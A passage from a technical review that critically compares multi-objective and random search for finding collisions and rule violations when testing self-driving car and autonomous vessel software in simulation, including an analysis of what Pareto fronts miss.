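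The two objectives conflict little. A crash near the start of the route gives a time to collision of zero and leaves most of the route unfinished, so it is close to the worst case on both. Under the paper's definitions, every collision is also a route failure, but on road 1 only 17 of MOEQT's 25 collisions are counted as violating both requirements. The joint counts are therefore hard to interpret.

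Wu and colleagues did not measure how severe or varied the collisions were, and some may have been near-copies of each other. They averaged the time to collision over all the steps of each run, and the mean of these averages for MOEQT's 15 collisions on road 2 was 0.000. This suggests that the car crashed in the first step each time, possibly into the same vehicle or pedestrian.

The comparison with random search is also less favourable to MOEQT when training is counted. MOEQT trained for 1,200 runs before the 100 test runs, apparently on each road separately. On road 4, it caused a collision in 34% of test runs and random search in 5%. At that rate, random search would have found about 65 collisions in 1,300 runs, compared with MOEQT's 34 in testing plus any in training. MOEQT would overtake random search after roughly 200 test runs, so it is a better choice for a tester who wants many collisions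 from one road than for one who wants a few from each of many roads.

### Emergency braking with two inputs

With only two inputs, a tester can check a search against a grid of the whole search space. Rigotti, Galbier and colleagues (2025) did this at the car-parts supplier Bosch in *Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization of AEB Systems*. In the CarMaker simulator, they tested an emergency braking system as the car approached a slower vehicle from behind, varying only the two vehicles' speeds.

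Their search minimised the shortest time to collision in each run and maximised jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which they used to measure discomfort. They took the 95th percentile of jerk in each run instead of the maximum to reduce the effect of outliers. The objectives partly conflict, because hard braking raises jerk but keeps the time to collision from falling further. A higher closing speed, however, can both shorten the time to collision and raise jerk. Neither objective measures the severity of a crash.

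| Measure | Grid | NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 528 | 120 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,800 | 1,129 |
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 7.35 | 7.28 |
| Distance from an ideal point (lower is better) | 5.04 | 5.47 |

NSGA-II used 77% fewer simulations than the grid search, but its hypervolume was 1% lower and its distance from the ideal point was 9% worse. It saved only 37% of the time because each of its simulations took about 9.4 seconds, compared with 3.4 for the grid search. The researchers don't explain why its simulations took longer.

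The grid was probably also coarser than reported. A spacing of 0.25 metres per second over the stated ranges would need more than 1,800 simulations, while a spacing of 0.5 would need about as many as were run. The grid's front is therefore an approximation, and a finer grid might have increased the gap.

The saving may be due more to the problem than to NSGA-II. With two inputs, an 11-by-11 grid needs 121 simulations, almost exactly as many as the search used. If the objectives change smoothly with speed, such a grid could also come close to the full hypervolume. Rigotti and colleagues did not try a grid of this size or a random sample of 120 scenarios. They report only one result for NSGA-II, so the variation between runs is unknown. They expect the advantage to grow with more inputs, but they tested only two.

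### Several self-driving cars in one scenario

In all these tests, only one vehicle ran the software under test. Failures can also come from two pieces of software that react to each other. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for such failures between features of a single car, such as cruise control and emergency braking. EVITA, the tool from *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, searches for them between cars that all run the software.

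EVITA counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path and a nearby vehicle, traffic light or road sign probably explains the change. It is designed to filter out routine replanning, such as small corrections in a bend. It sorts interactions into eight types by the direction the planned end point moved: forward, backward, left, right or one of the four diagonals.

EVITA searches for scenarios with few cars, many interactions and varied interactions. The first two objectives conflict, because each extra car can add interactions. The last two can reward the same thing, because EVITA represents a scenario by how often each type of interaction occurred and measures variety as the distance to the most similar earlier scenario. If the only earlier scenario had five changes to the left, a new one with 30 changes to the left would be at a distance of 25, while one with five to the left and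 five to the right would be at a distance of 5. The search would therefore treat the repetitive scenario as the more novel one.

The researchers tested two driving systems. FrenetiX, a path planner, drove on five highway and suburban road networks, and each three-hour search produced 200 to 400 scenarios. Baidu's Apollo drove on a street block in Sunnyvale, California, with traffic lights and stop signs, and each search produced 470 to 570 scenarios. The researchers give the Apollo budget as 24 hours in one place and 12 CPU-hours in another, but at 76 to 92 seconds per scenario, the number of scenarios is consistent with 12 hours. They ran every search ten times. They compared EVITA with DoppelTest, another multi-objective search for scenarios with several self-driving cars, which uses the oracles directly as objectives.

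The comparison of EVITA with DoppelTest also included a count of distinct collisions, classified by point of impact, relative speed and relative angle. Eight points of impact and eleven bands each for speed and angle give 968 possible types. With FrenetiX, EVITA found significantly more distinct collisions than DoppelTest on all five networks, with large effect sizes. It also found more collisions in total on four of the networks, with no significant difference on the fifth. With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 types.

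The researchers conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit that conclusion, but the Apollo results don't. On Apollo, EVITA and DoppelTest produced a similar number of interactions and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied, yet EVITA found more than three times as many types of collision. Starting speed doesn't seem to explain the gap either. DoppelTest starts every car from rest and EVITA normally doesn't, but the researchers report that EVITA's results held when they repeated its experiments with cars starting from rest.

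Impact speed helps define the collision types, but the search doesn't try to increase it. Collisions from both tools clustered around relative speeds of 10 and 20 kilometres per hour. EVITA found more varied collisions, but there was no evidence that they were more severe.

Most of EVITA's FrenetiX scenarios had two to four cars, while most of DoppelTest's had five to eight. The smaller scenarios should make EVITA's failures easier to debug. With Apollo, EVITA also found more cases of speeding and running red lights, and slightly more failures to stop at stop signs.

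### Which baselines the studies used

Studies on cars rarely compare a multi-objective search with a single-objective search given the same budget. Without that comparison, a low time to collision or a high hypervolume doesn't show that a tester needed several objectives.

| Study | Random search | Single-objective search | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, pedestrian warning | Yes | No | NSGA-II without a surrogate model |
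| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, emergency braking | No | No | NSGA-II without a decision tree |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No | Two simpler versions of EMOOD |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, without equal training runs | Yes, with equal weights | None |
| Rigotti and colleagues | No | No | Grid of simulations |
| *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* | No | No | DoppelTest |

Only Wu and colleagues compared a search on several objectives with a search on one, and their multi-objective method doesn't return a Pareto front. None of the six studies therefore shows whether a front gives a tester more severe or more varied failures than repeated searches for a single worst case. The 2016 study of pedestrian warnings argued that combining the objectives into one total would mean adding times to distances, and that engineers want to see several kinds of critical situation, such as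 pedestrians at the edge of the camera's view. These are good reasons to prefer a front, but the study didn't compare one with a weighted sum.

The EVITA paper compares its tool only with DoppelTest, which it describes as the only open-source tool of its kind. It does not compare the tool with TIAV, an earlier single-objective search for dangerous situations among several self-driving cars, although TIAV was an obvious candidate.

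Other recent work searches for collisions in stages instead. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) first finds conflicts between road users, then uses them to find a broader range of collisions. Such methods are difficult to compare with multi-objective searches because each team uses its own driving system, simulator and definition of a scenario. *Drivora* (2026) offers a common platform that connects 12 driving systems to interchangeable search algorithms and can run scenarios in parallel, but it leaves a broad comparison of testing methods for future work.

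## What have multi-objective searches found in tests of vessels?

The International Maritime Organization's manoeuvring standards allow most ships up to 15 ship lengths to stop from near full speed, which is 2.7 kilometres for a ship of 183 metres. A dangerous encounter can begin many minutes before the closest approach, and by the time the ships look dangerously close it may be too late to act. Wind and current also push a vessel sideways, so its software has to correct for drift even with no other traffic nearby. Open water has no lanes, and several ships can converge from different directions.

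There is much less evidence on multi-objective search for vessels than for cars. Only one of the studies below uses it to look for misbehaviour in navigation software, and its scenarios include no other ships. A second uses NSGA-II to set up encounters but doesn't test navigation software in them. The other studies don't build a Pareto front. None of them counts distinct kinds of collision, as the EVITA study did for cars, or searches for more severe ones.

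### Pushing a single vessel off its route

Nylænder and colleagues built WPgen, a search that moves a vessel's waypoints, for a European project on robots that change their own behaviour when conditions change. The project needs test routes on which a vessel ought to adapt, of the kind that wind, current or an obstacle might force on it in practice. WPgen tries to move the waypoints as little as possible while making the vessel's path as unstable as possible. Instability is the number of positions the simulator records on each leg divided by the leg's planned length, summed over all legs.

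The instability formula has two weaknesses beyond its dependence on the original leg length. If the simulator records positions at regular intervals, a vessel that merely slows down has more recorded positions and so looks less stable. If the vessel never reaches a waypoint, the run has fewer legs to add up, so the runs that went most wrong can get lower scores. Neither objective measures criticality or severity.

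The researchers tested three vessels from the Marine Systems Simulator, a toolbox for modelling marine craft. Mariner is a tanker with six planned waypoints, and Remus100 and Nspauv are underwater vehicles with seven each. The first waypoint stays fixed, which leaves ten inputs for Mariner (five waypoints with two coordinates each) and 18 for each underwater vehicle (six waypoints with three coordinates each). The search could move each coordinate by up to 400 metres for Mariner and 150 metres for the underwater vehicles.

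Each search ran a population of 10 for 1,000 rounds, or 10,000 simulations. The three versions of WPgen differ only in their first population:

- The seeded start copies the planned route and moves one waypoint at random in each copy. Half the copies get a second random move, and about one in eight gets a third.
- The mixed start fills half the population this way and half with random routes.
- The random start uses random routes only.

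Every version also includes the planned route itself, which never leaves the front because no other route has a change of zero.

Nylænder and colleagues ran each version and a random search of the same size 30 times per vessel. They compared hypervolumes and labelled each leg of the routes on the fronts. A leg is stable if none of the vessel's measured angles, such as its roll, keeps oscillating, unstable if at least one does, and missing if the vessel fails to reach the waypoint. Together, the labels of a route's legs define its path type. The researchers counted 40 possible types for Mariner and 74 for each underwater vehicle.

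| Vessel | First population | Hypervolume compared with random search | Missing legs | Share of possible path types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner | Seeded | Better | 0% | 10% |
| Mariner | Mixed | Better | 0% | 12% |
| Mariner | Random | Better | 0% | 13% |
| Remus100 | Seeded | Worse | 5.1% | 23% |
| Remus100 | Mixed | Better | 6.5% | 30% |
| Remus100 | Random | Better | 6.7% | 38% |
| Nspauv | Seeded | No significant difference | 2.0% | 36% |
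| Nspauv | Mixed | No significant difference | 5.7% | 71% |
| Nspauv | Random | No significant difference | 4.9% | 75% |

All the significant differences had large effect sizes, but random search is a weak baseline for this problem. A random Mariner route moves ten coordinates by up to 400 metres each, for a typical total change of about 730 metres, so random search almost never produces a slightly altered route. Slightly altered routes are one end of the front, where any method that can refine the planned route should do better. The tie on Nspauv is therefore surprising, and the researchers leave open why the results differ so much between vessels.

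On Nspauv, all three versions had similar hypervolumes, but the version with a random start found about twice as many path types as the seeded one.

The seeded search, which stays close to the known route, produced less variety because its ten starting routes are near-copies of one another, most with only one or two waypoints moved. The vehicle will usually behave as before on legs far from a moved waypoint, so many of the routes share a path type. Combining two near-copies mostly gives another near-copy, and the first objective favors small changes throughout the search. On both underwater vehicles, the seeded search also produced fewer missing legs, the most serious of the three outcomes. Nylænder and colleagues recommend it only to testers who want to study one particular set of waypoints.

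The underwater path-type percentages cannot be averages over single fronts, as the study describes them, because a population of 10 can put at most 10 routes on a front, which is under 14% of the 74 types. The ranking of the three versions is probably still sound, since the same calculation applies to all of them. The share of unstable legs on Mariner was 81% to 83% for every version, but this is hard to interpret because the study gives no figure for the planned route or for random search, and the tanker may oscillate on almost any route. The simulated environment was fixed, so the results don't show the effect of stronger wind or a different current.

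### Several ships and rules that conflict

The COLREGs mostly describe the duties two vessels have to each other. In *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Frey, Kargén and Varró (2025) define geometrically when these duties apply. A rule applies when two ships are within sight of each other and on a collision course. The bearing of the other ship, measured clockwise from the own ship's bow, determines which rule. Within 5 degrees of the bow, the encounter is head-on. From 5 to 112.5 degrees, the other ship is crossing from starboard, and from 247.5 to 355 degrees it is crossing from port. A bearing in the remaining sector, behind the ship, makes the encounter an overtaking.

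These duties can conflict when a third ship is present. If one ship approaches from starboard and another from port, both on a collision course, the own ship must give way to the first and hold its course for the second, but it cannot do both. Frey and colleagues call such an encounter ambiguous. A strict oracle that checked each pair separately would fail every possible manoeuvre, including the safest one. Frey and colleagues argue that ambiguous encounters need systematic testing because the COLREGs deliberately leave much to human judgement.

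They also found a gap that involves only two ships. A small, fast ship and a large, slow one can be on a collision course while each has the other on its port side, so neither has the duty to give way to a ship on its starboard side. The gap arises only because ships have length and width. Two points on an exact collision course could not be in this position. A mariner might not notice the gap, because the COLREGs say that a vessel in doubt about whether a meeting is head-on should assume that it is. Software that identifies head-on meetings by a fixed limit of 5 degrees would not make that assumption.

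Recorded traffic contains few encounters of this kind. The CommonOcean benchmark, a collection of encounters taken from ships' position reports, contained 3,222 encounters with two vessels, 72 with three and 4 with four. By the researchers' definition, the COLREGs covered only 30.8% of the two-vessel encounters and none of those with three or four.

Frey and colleagues use NSGA-II to construct encounters, varying each ship's position, heading, speed and length. Every other ship must be within sight of the own ship and on a collision course with it, and no two of the other ships may be on a collision course. The objectives measure how far an encounter is from meeting these conditions. All of them can reach zero at once, in which case the front is a single point and the tester has no trade-offs to examine.

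The researchers compared this with rejection sampling, which draws placements at random from suitable regions and discards those that break a condition. Each pair of ships has one condition, so the number of conditions grows from 1 with two ships to 15 with six.

| Ships | Success: NSGA-II | Success: rejection sampling | Median time: NSGA-II | Median time: rejection sampling | Ambiguous: NSGA-II | Ambiguous: rejection sampling |
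|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.33 s | 11.3 s | 39% | 56% |
| 4 | 100% | 9.4% | 0.77 s | timed out | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 2.29 s | timed out | 67% | none generated |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 7.58 s | timed out | 62% | none generated |

With four ships, rejection sampling took about 91 minutes to find each usable encounter, while NSGA-II took about 2 seconds. Rejection sampling was competitive only with two ships. But in the three- and four-ship cases where both methods worked, a larger share of the encounters from rejection sampling was ambiguous. This may be because a genetic search such as NSGA-II tends to settle wherever its population first finds a solution.

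To measure variety, Frey and colleagues group encounters by which ships are crossing, overtaking or meeting head-on, and count how many of the possible groups a method reaches. Coverage fell for both methods as the number of ships increased. In an earlier presentation, *Automated Scene Generation for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles (ASVs)*, Frey, Kargén and Varró (2024) describe a remedy, which is to list all the groups first and then run a separate NSGA-II search for each. This covered 100% of the groups for three to six ships, while a single joint search covered every group only with three ships. The joint search was faster on average for up to five ships, and the separate searches were faster with six. For every number of ships tested, both approaches found a solution within four minutes at least 93% of the time.

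These results describe starting positions that are critical in the sense that a collision will follow if nobody acts. Frey and colleagues ran no navigation software, so the results don't show how many of the encounters would end in a failure. A method could cover every group of encounters and still find only one kind of failure, or none. But testers could use the list of multi-ship situations as a starting point in a search for failures.

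### Teaching other ships to collide

Most of the other recent work trains a program to steer the surrounding ships. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft, uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely way a system can fail. At each step the program chooses a disturbance, such as a new heading for another vessel, and receives a larger penalty for less likely disturbances. It gets a reward if the system fails, and a further penalty equal to the remaining distance to a failure if the run ends without one. The method adds these terms into one number, so it doesn't produce a Pareto front, and none of the terms measures severity.

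Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, used multi-objective search to test an earlier version of the software for milliAmpere 2, a small passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry crossed a canal about 400 times during a three-week trial in 2022. The planner they tested avoids other vessels only by changing the ferry's speed along a fixed path, so it does not fully follow the COLREGs.

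At first, most of the failures were other vessels ramming the ferry while it stood still. The researchers did not consider these faults in collision avoidance, so they changed the oracle to count a failure only if the ferry was moving. They then compared a version of the method that had access to the simulator's internal state with one that could only choose random seeds. Over 50,000 runs each, the first found 4,493 failures (9%) and the second 4,035 (8.1%). They did not run a random search, so it is unclear how much either version gained from learning.

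Many of these failures may be nearly identical or unfair tests of the ferry. The oracle records a collision when the ferry enters a diamond-shaped zone around the other vessel, which extends 32.5 metres ahead of it and 22.5 metres to the sides and rear. The zone includes room for both vessels and a safety margin, so some of the collisions would be near misses. In one of the examples the researchers examined closely, the other vessel turned towards the ferry seven seconds before impact. The planner updates its traffic data only every four seconds, so it had one or two updates in which to detect the turn. The researchers sorted collisions loosely into side, bow and stern impacts but did not count each type. They chose the cases to discuss by likelihood and by how interesting they looked, and say a detailed study of the failures is still under way.

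Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, use two hostile ships at once. An earlier version of their method, with one hostile ship, found near-collisions but no collisions. Their simulator models wind, surface current, engine and rudder. The collision-avoidance software is deliberately simple and reacts only to whichever ship looks most dangerous, cutting the throttle to half and turning to starboard by a fixed angle. It cannot consider two threats together, so the researchers knew in advance what weakness the hostile ships could exploit.

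Each hostile ship can add up to five waypoints during a run, with turns of at most 30 degrees. Its reward favours interception early on and smooth steering later. The researchers trained with each of three learning algorithms on 100 traffic cases and repeated each training five times. They counted how many of the 100 cases ended in a collision involving the own ship.

| Learning algorithm | Mean share of cases with a collision | Range over five trainings | Mean number of steering decisions before a collision |
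|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO (has a memory of earlier observations) | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.6 |
| PPO (the same method without memory) | 65.2% | 58–71% | 5.4 |
| SAC (explores more widely) | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.0 |

The researchers favour recurrent PPO, the version with memory, but its lead over the version without memory is small. The A12 effect size, calculated from five scores for each version, is 0.60. Against SAC, A12 is 1.0 because every recurrent PPO result beat every SAC result.

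SAC found the fewest collisions, but it found one that the two PPO versions missed, in a case where the own ship was much faster than both hostile ships. The PPO versions kept to fairly straight courses and failed, while SAC steered one ship onto a wide intercepting course and then turned it sharply into a collision. A collision count alone would favour the PPO versions, but a tester who used all three algorithms would find a wider range of failures. The study describes this variety only through six example cases and the number of steering decisions, so it doesn't show how many different kinds of collision each algorithm found.

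The collision rates also don't measure how much the training added, because Sitorus and colleagues tested on the same 100 cases they trained on and did not report how often the own ship collides when the other ships keep to their original routes or choose waypoints at random. Each training run took more than five days on average. When the researchers changed the avoidance software to turn to port instead of starboard, a trained program's collision rate dropped from 68% to 19%. Another 10 million training steps on a mix of both versions raised it to 55%. A tester who updates the software may therefore have to repeat much of the training.

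Neither of these two studies uses the COLREGs as an oracle, but *Falsification-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Motion Planning* (Müller, 2025) does. It expresses the traffic rules in a formal logic that a computer can check, searches for encounters in which the vessel breaks them, and uses those encounters to train the vessel's planner. In tests with two vessels on the open sea, the trained planner followed the rules more consistently. This is evidence that the violations were useful for training, but it gives little information about how varied or severe they were. The tests also leave out the conflicts of duty that arise with a third ship.

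### Encounters learned from real traffic

Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026), in *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, describe a trade-off between realism and diversity. Testers can build encounters with any geometry by hand, but the ships may not move as real ships do. Replaying recorded traffic gives real movements, but only the encounters that happened, few of which are near misses.

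They try to get both by training a generative model on one year of ships' position reports from the Singapore Strait, which contained 1,094 northbound and 2,310 southbound tracks. The model generates new tracks for each route, and a second step combines them into encounters. For crossing and head-on encounters, this step takes 192 tracks from each route and shifts one ship's timing by up to five minutes either way in steps of 30 seconds, which gives 774,144 combinations. It keeps those in which the ships pass within 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres) and meet limits on the predicted distance and time of closest approach.

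The study reports variety as the spread of the distance and time to the closest point of approach and of the angle between the ships' courses. Crossing encounters had the widest spread of distances and times, while head-on encounters clustered near a distance of zero. Course angles clustered near 90 degrees for crossing and 180 for head-on, and were small for overtaking. Much of the pattern in course angles comes from the method, which discards ship pairs whose relative motion doesn't fit the intended encounter type.

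The generated tracks also stay close to the recorded ones, because a calibration step pulls their average position and spread towards those of the real traffic. With calibration, the generated tracks covered an area 98% as large as the real tracks did on one route and 99.8% as large on the other, compared with 84% and 89% without it. The model can therefore produce many new combinations of familiar movements, but it is unlikely to produce a ship that leaves its usual route or turns the wrong way. WPgen's seeded start had a similar limitation, since it stayed near what was already known.

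No navigation software reacts to the other ship in these encounters, so Sun and colleagues report no failures. They measure criticality by how close the ships come, treating each ship as a point. They describe their example encounters as close but free of collisions, with predicted closest distances of about 93 metres. The median southbound ship is 183 metres long, so the hulls could touch in some encounters at that distance.

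## Does a Pareto front cover all the ways a system fails?

A Pareto front leaves out every failure that a worse one dominates. Suppose in one parking run the car is moving at 2 metres per second when it hits a pedestrian who stepped out early, and in another it is moving at 2.5 when it hits one who stepped out late. Both runs have the smallest possible distance, so the faster one dominates, and the front omits the slower one even if a different fault caused it. In their 2024 parking study, Sorokin and colleagues argue that Pareto-based testing therefore can't cover a system's failures well, and they support this with an experiment in which random search covered them better.

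### The dimension argument

The argument assumes that the search optimises several numerical objectives by dominance, and that the oracle marks a region of objective values with as many dimensions as there are objectives. The parking oracles meet the second condition. For example, "a score above 0.7 and a speed above 1 metre per second" is a two-dimensional rectangle on a plot of speed against distance score.

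The front has fewer dimensions than the rectangle. Only the closest pass at each speed can be on the front, so it has at most one point per speed and forms a curve or a few pieces of one. Emmerich and Deutz give the general rule that on a front with m objectives, the values of any m − 1 determine the last, so the front has at most m − 1 dimensions.

Sorokin and colleagues make a similar claim about the inputs. If none of the n inputs is redundant, the failure region has n dimensions, but they say the Pareto set has at most n − 1. With two inputs, the Pareto set would be at most a line through an area of failures.

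The claim about objective values is correct, but the claim about inputs isn't true in general, because the dimension of the Pareto set depends mainly on the number of objectives. At a Pareto-optimal scenario, no small change to the inputs improves every objective. For smooth objectives, this means there is a weighted sum of the objectives that no small change improves to first order. The m weights add up to 1, so only m − 1 of them can vary freely. *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) uses these weights as coordinates for the optimal points. *Hierarchical stratification of Pareto sets* (2014) states that with convex objectives the Pareto set is shaped like a simplex with m − 1 dimensions, which is a line segment for two objectives, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

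The parking search has two objectives and three inputs, so its Pareto set should normally be a curve inside a three-dimensional box. Sorokin and colleagues' limit would allow a surface, which has one more dimension. With more objectives than inputs, however, the Pareto set can fill a whole region of the input space.

A search with two inputs and three objectives shows how. Let the objectives be the distances from a scenario to three fixed points A, B and C in the plane of inputs, all of which the search minimises. Every point p in the triangle ABC is a weighted average of the corners,

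p = aA + bB + cC, with a, b, c ≥ 0 and a + b + c = 1.

For any step d away from p, it follows that

a d·(A − p) + b d·(B − p) + c d·(C − p) = 0.

The three terms can't all be positive, so for at least one corner with a positive weight, say A, the product d·(A − p) is zero or negative. Then

|p + d − A|² = |p − A|² − 2 d·(A − p) + |d|² > |p − A|²,

so the step takes the scenario farther from A. No scenario is better than p on all three objectives, and p is Pareto-optimal. From any point outside the triangle, moving to the nearest point of the triangle shortens all three distances. The Pareto set is therefore exactly the triangle, and it covers any failure region inside it.

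The driving searches published so far have rarely used more objectives than inputs, so this exception matters little for them. For example, Luo and colleagues' search for combinations of broken requirements had seven objectives and at least 12 inputs.

Ties are a more practical exception. Every run in which the parking car hits the pedestrian at its top speed of 3 metres per second has the worst possible value on both objectives. If that happens over a range of pedestrian speeds and starting times, all those runs are Pareto-optimal and form a surface. NSGA-II would still keep few of them, because runs with equal objective values have small crowding distances.

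The dimension argument also doesn't show how far the missed failures are from the ones on the front. Any finite set of simulated scenarios has zero dimensions, including one produced by random search. A curve can also wind through a region and pass close to every point in it, or the region can be a thin sliver around the curve. The argument proves that a typical front can't contain every failure, but finding out how much it misses requires measurement.

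### The experiment on parking and handwritten digits

Sorokin and colleagues compared random search with NSGA-II, a diversified version of NSGA-II and the particle swarm algorithm OMOPSO. Each search ran 2,000 simulations on the parking system or 1,000 tests on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits.

In the digit tests, the search started from an image of a 5 that the network classified correctly and shifted the points that define its strokes. One objective was the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit, and the other was the average brightness of the strokes. The search minimised both, since faint digits are harder for the network to classify. The three oracles counted an image as a failure when the confidence difference fell below −0.5, −0.7 and −0.95 respectively. Neither objective relates to physical harm, so the digit results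 concern only the number and spread of errors.

The researchers ran each method ten times on each system and used 20 different starting images for the digits. They measured coverage by Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), the average distance from each known failure to the nearest one that the search found, so lower is better. The known failures for parking came from the grid of 15,625 simulations, 558 of which failed under the loosest oracle. Those for the digits came from a grid of 1,000 images.

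The table shows the parking results. The failure counts come from one run of each method, and the CID values are means over ten runs.

| Method | Failures, loosest oracle | CID, loosest | CID, middle | Failures, strictest oracle | CID, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89 | 0.073 | 0.171 | 10 | 0.272 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 | 0.326 | 5 | 0.451 |
| Diversified NSGA-II | 137 | 0.153 | 0.243 | 69 | 0.313 |
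| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 | 0.338 | 111 | 0.438 |

Under the loosest oracle, NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random search, but the average known failure was about three times as far from the nearest one NSGA-II found as from the nearest one random search found. NSGA-II's failures were clustered in the search space, while those from random search were scattered. Its coverage also varied more, with a standard deviation in CID of 0.055, compared with 0.004 for random search.

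Random search still had the best average when Sorokin and colleagues replaced the grid with smaller grids or with scenarios chosen to lie as far apart as possible. It was significantly better than plain NSGA-II and OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered three oracles on each of the two systems. The exception was NSGA-II under the strictest parking oracle (p = 0.084). The researchers conclude that the two methods performed equally there, but the A12 effect size was 0.23, so NSGA-II covered the failures better in only about a quarter of the pairs of runs. Ten runs per method were probably too few to settle whether the two methods differ.

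The strict oracles require closer passes, and in the parking study also higher speeds, so they select more dangerous runs. A search doesn't get a better CID score for finding the most dangerous of these runs.

### What the added diversity achieved

The diversified version of NSGA-II adds a third objective, the distance from earlier tests in an archive, and replaces the most dominated scenarios with random ones in each round. The study reports that this version closed 52.1% of the gap between NSGA-II and random search, averaged over both systems. Based on the values in the table, it closed 49% of the gap under the loosest parking oracle, 57% under the middle one and 75% under the strictest.

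The modified NSGA-II covered the failures significantly better than plain NSGA-II in four of the six combinations of system and oracle. Random search covered them significantly better than the modified version in four of the six, and the other two showed no significant difference. The study didn't test the two changes to NSGA-II separately, so part of the improvement may come from mixing in random search. The improvement came with fewer failures, 137 compared with 429 in the runs under the loosest oracle.

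### Finding the first failure

Sorokin and colleagues conclude that Pareto-based search is better for finding individual failures quickly. On average, NSGA-II found its first parking failure after 1.5 iterations under the loosest oracle, 4.5 under the middle one and 3.4 under the strictest, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random search.

The figures for the loosest oracle are hard to explain, and the study doesn't say what an iteration means for random search. If it is a round of 40 simulations, a random search with a 3.6% failure rate should need about 1.3 rounds on average to find its first failure, which is close to what NSGA-II needed. NSGA-II starts from scenarios spread across the search space, so it probably found most of its first failures before it had bred any new scenarios.

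The advantage under the stricter oracles is more plausible, since failures there are rare enough that several rounds of guidance can help. But every failure under the strictest oracle also counts as a failure under the middle one, so in the same runs NSGA-II could not have taken longer to find its first failure under the middle oracle than under the strictest. The two averages seem to come from different runs, which suggests that chance explains some of the differences.

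### Why random search covered more

The experiment doesn't test the dimension argument directly, because Sorokin and colleagues scored every failure that a method found during the search, including the dominated ones. NSGA-II's population held 40 scenarios, so at least 389 of the 429 failures were not on its final front. A direct test would score only the front and vary the number of objectives.

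The result is better explained by the way NSGA-II creates new scenarios from its best ones. Once it has found a cluster of dangerous runs, most of its later simulations land nearby. NSGA-II can therefore be good at finding the Pareto front and still cover failures poorly. Arif and colleagues found that it usually recovered the front sooner than a random order did on their image, text and code models, but they only asked it to find the front.

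Testers could also store every failure the search finds, not just those on the Pareto front. This requires no extra simulations, although the stored failures may still come from only part of the failure region.

Both systems suited random search because they have few inputs. The parking system has three, and the digit grid also implies three, since it has 1,000 points with 10 values per input. If 2,000 random scenarios are spread over three inputs, neighbours are typically about 8% of each input's range apart (2,000 to the power −1/3), compared with about 47% for ten inputs.

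Failures may also become much rarer as the number of inputs grows. If a scenario fails only when every input lies in a particular third of its range, then with three inputs 1 scenario in 27 fails. This is close to the parking system's rate, and 2,000 random scenarios would contain about 74 failures. With ten inputs, 1 in 59,049 fails, and only about 1 in 30 random searches of that size would find any failure. But if seven of the ten inputs don't affect the outcome, the rate stays at 1 in 27. The failure rate therefore depends more on how many inputs affect the outcome than on how many the tester varies.

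Failures were even more common in the digit tests, where 18% to 27% of the grid failed, depending on the oracle. At those rates, random search finds roughly 180 to 270 scattered failures in 1,000 tests, so guiding the search can add little.

Which method covers more also depends on the number of simulations. On the parking system, random search had consistently better coverage than NSGA-II only after at least 300 simulations. It overtook the diversified version after 500 simulations under the middle oracle and 1,500 under the strictest. Many driving searches can run far fewer. In one of the set-ups in *SimFusion*, a six-hour search using only the detailed simulator completed 60 to 90 runs, so the parking result is weak evidence of which method would cover more there.

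Sorokin and colleagues did not analyze the causes of the failures in their study, so we don't know whether the 89 scattered parking failures revealed a fault that the 429 clustered ones did not.

### Later tests on driving software

No published study has repeated the parking experiment on a driving system with many more inputs. The closest studies count clusters of similar failures, which does not require dividing the search space into a grid.

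*Dynasto* compares genetic and random search for the starting conditions of driving scenarios in which a trained program controls other traffic. The genetic search found slightly more clusters of failures on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both searches used the trained program, which was already steering towards failures, so even the random search wasn't purely random.

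In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues used NSGA-II on three driving scenarios with 3, 4 and about 10 inputs. They clustered the failures by recorded features such as the smallest distance, the time to collision and the hardest braking. They didn't include a random search, so the study can't confirm or overturn the parking result. It shows that more failures need not mean more variety, even when every method uses NSGA-II.

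The table compares three ways of evaluating the scenarios that NSGA-II proposes. The first runs each one in the detailed simulator. The second replaces some of those runs with a surrogate model. The third, *SimFusion*, sends a scenario to a faster, simpler simulator when a trained classifier predicts that both simulators will give the same verdict. Each cell shows the average number of failures per search, confirmed in the detailed simulator, and the share of all known clusters that the method reached.

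| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | With a surrogate model | *SimFusion* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (3 inputs) | 76 failures, 60% | 164 failures, 11% | 247 failures, 94% |
| Car cutting in (4 inputs) | 129 failures, 83% | 88 failures, 17% | 177 failures, 100% |
| Highway lane change (about 10 inputs) | 16 failures, 77% | 37 failures, 55% | 44 failures, 88% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone but covered less than a fifth as many clusters. The pattern was the same but weaker in the lane-change scenario. *SimFusion* had both the most failures and the widest coverage in all three scenarios, so finding many failures doesn't always conflict with finding varied ones. But in the pedestrian scenario, its failures were spread less evenly over the clusters than those of the detailed simulator alone,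 with an entropy of 43% compared with 80%. None of these figures measures how severe the failures were.

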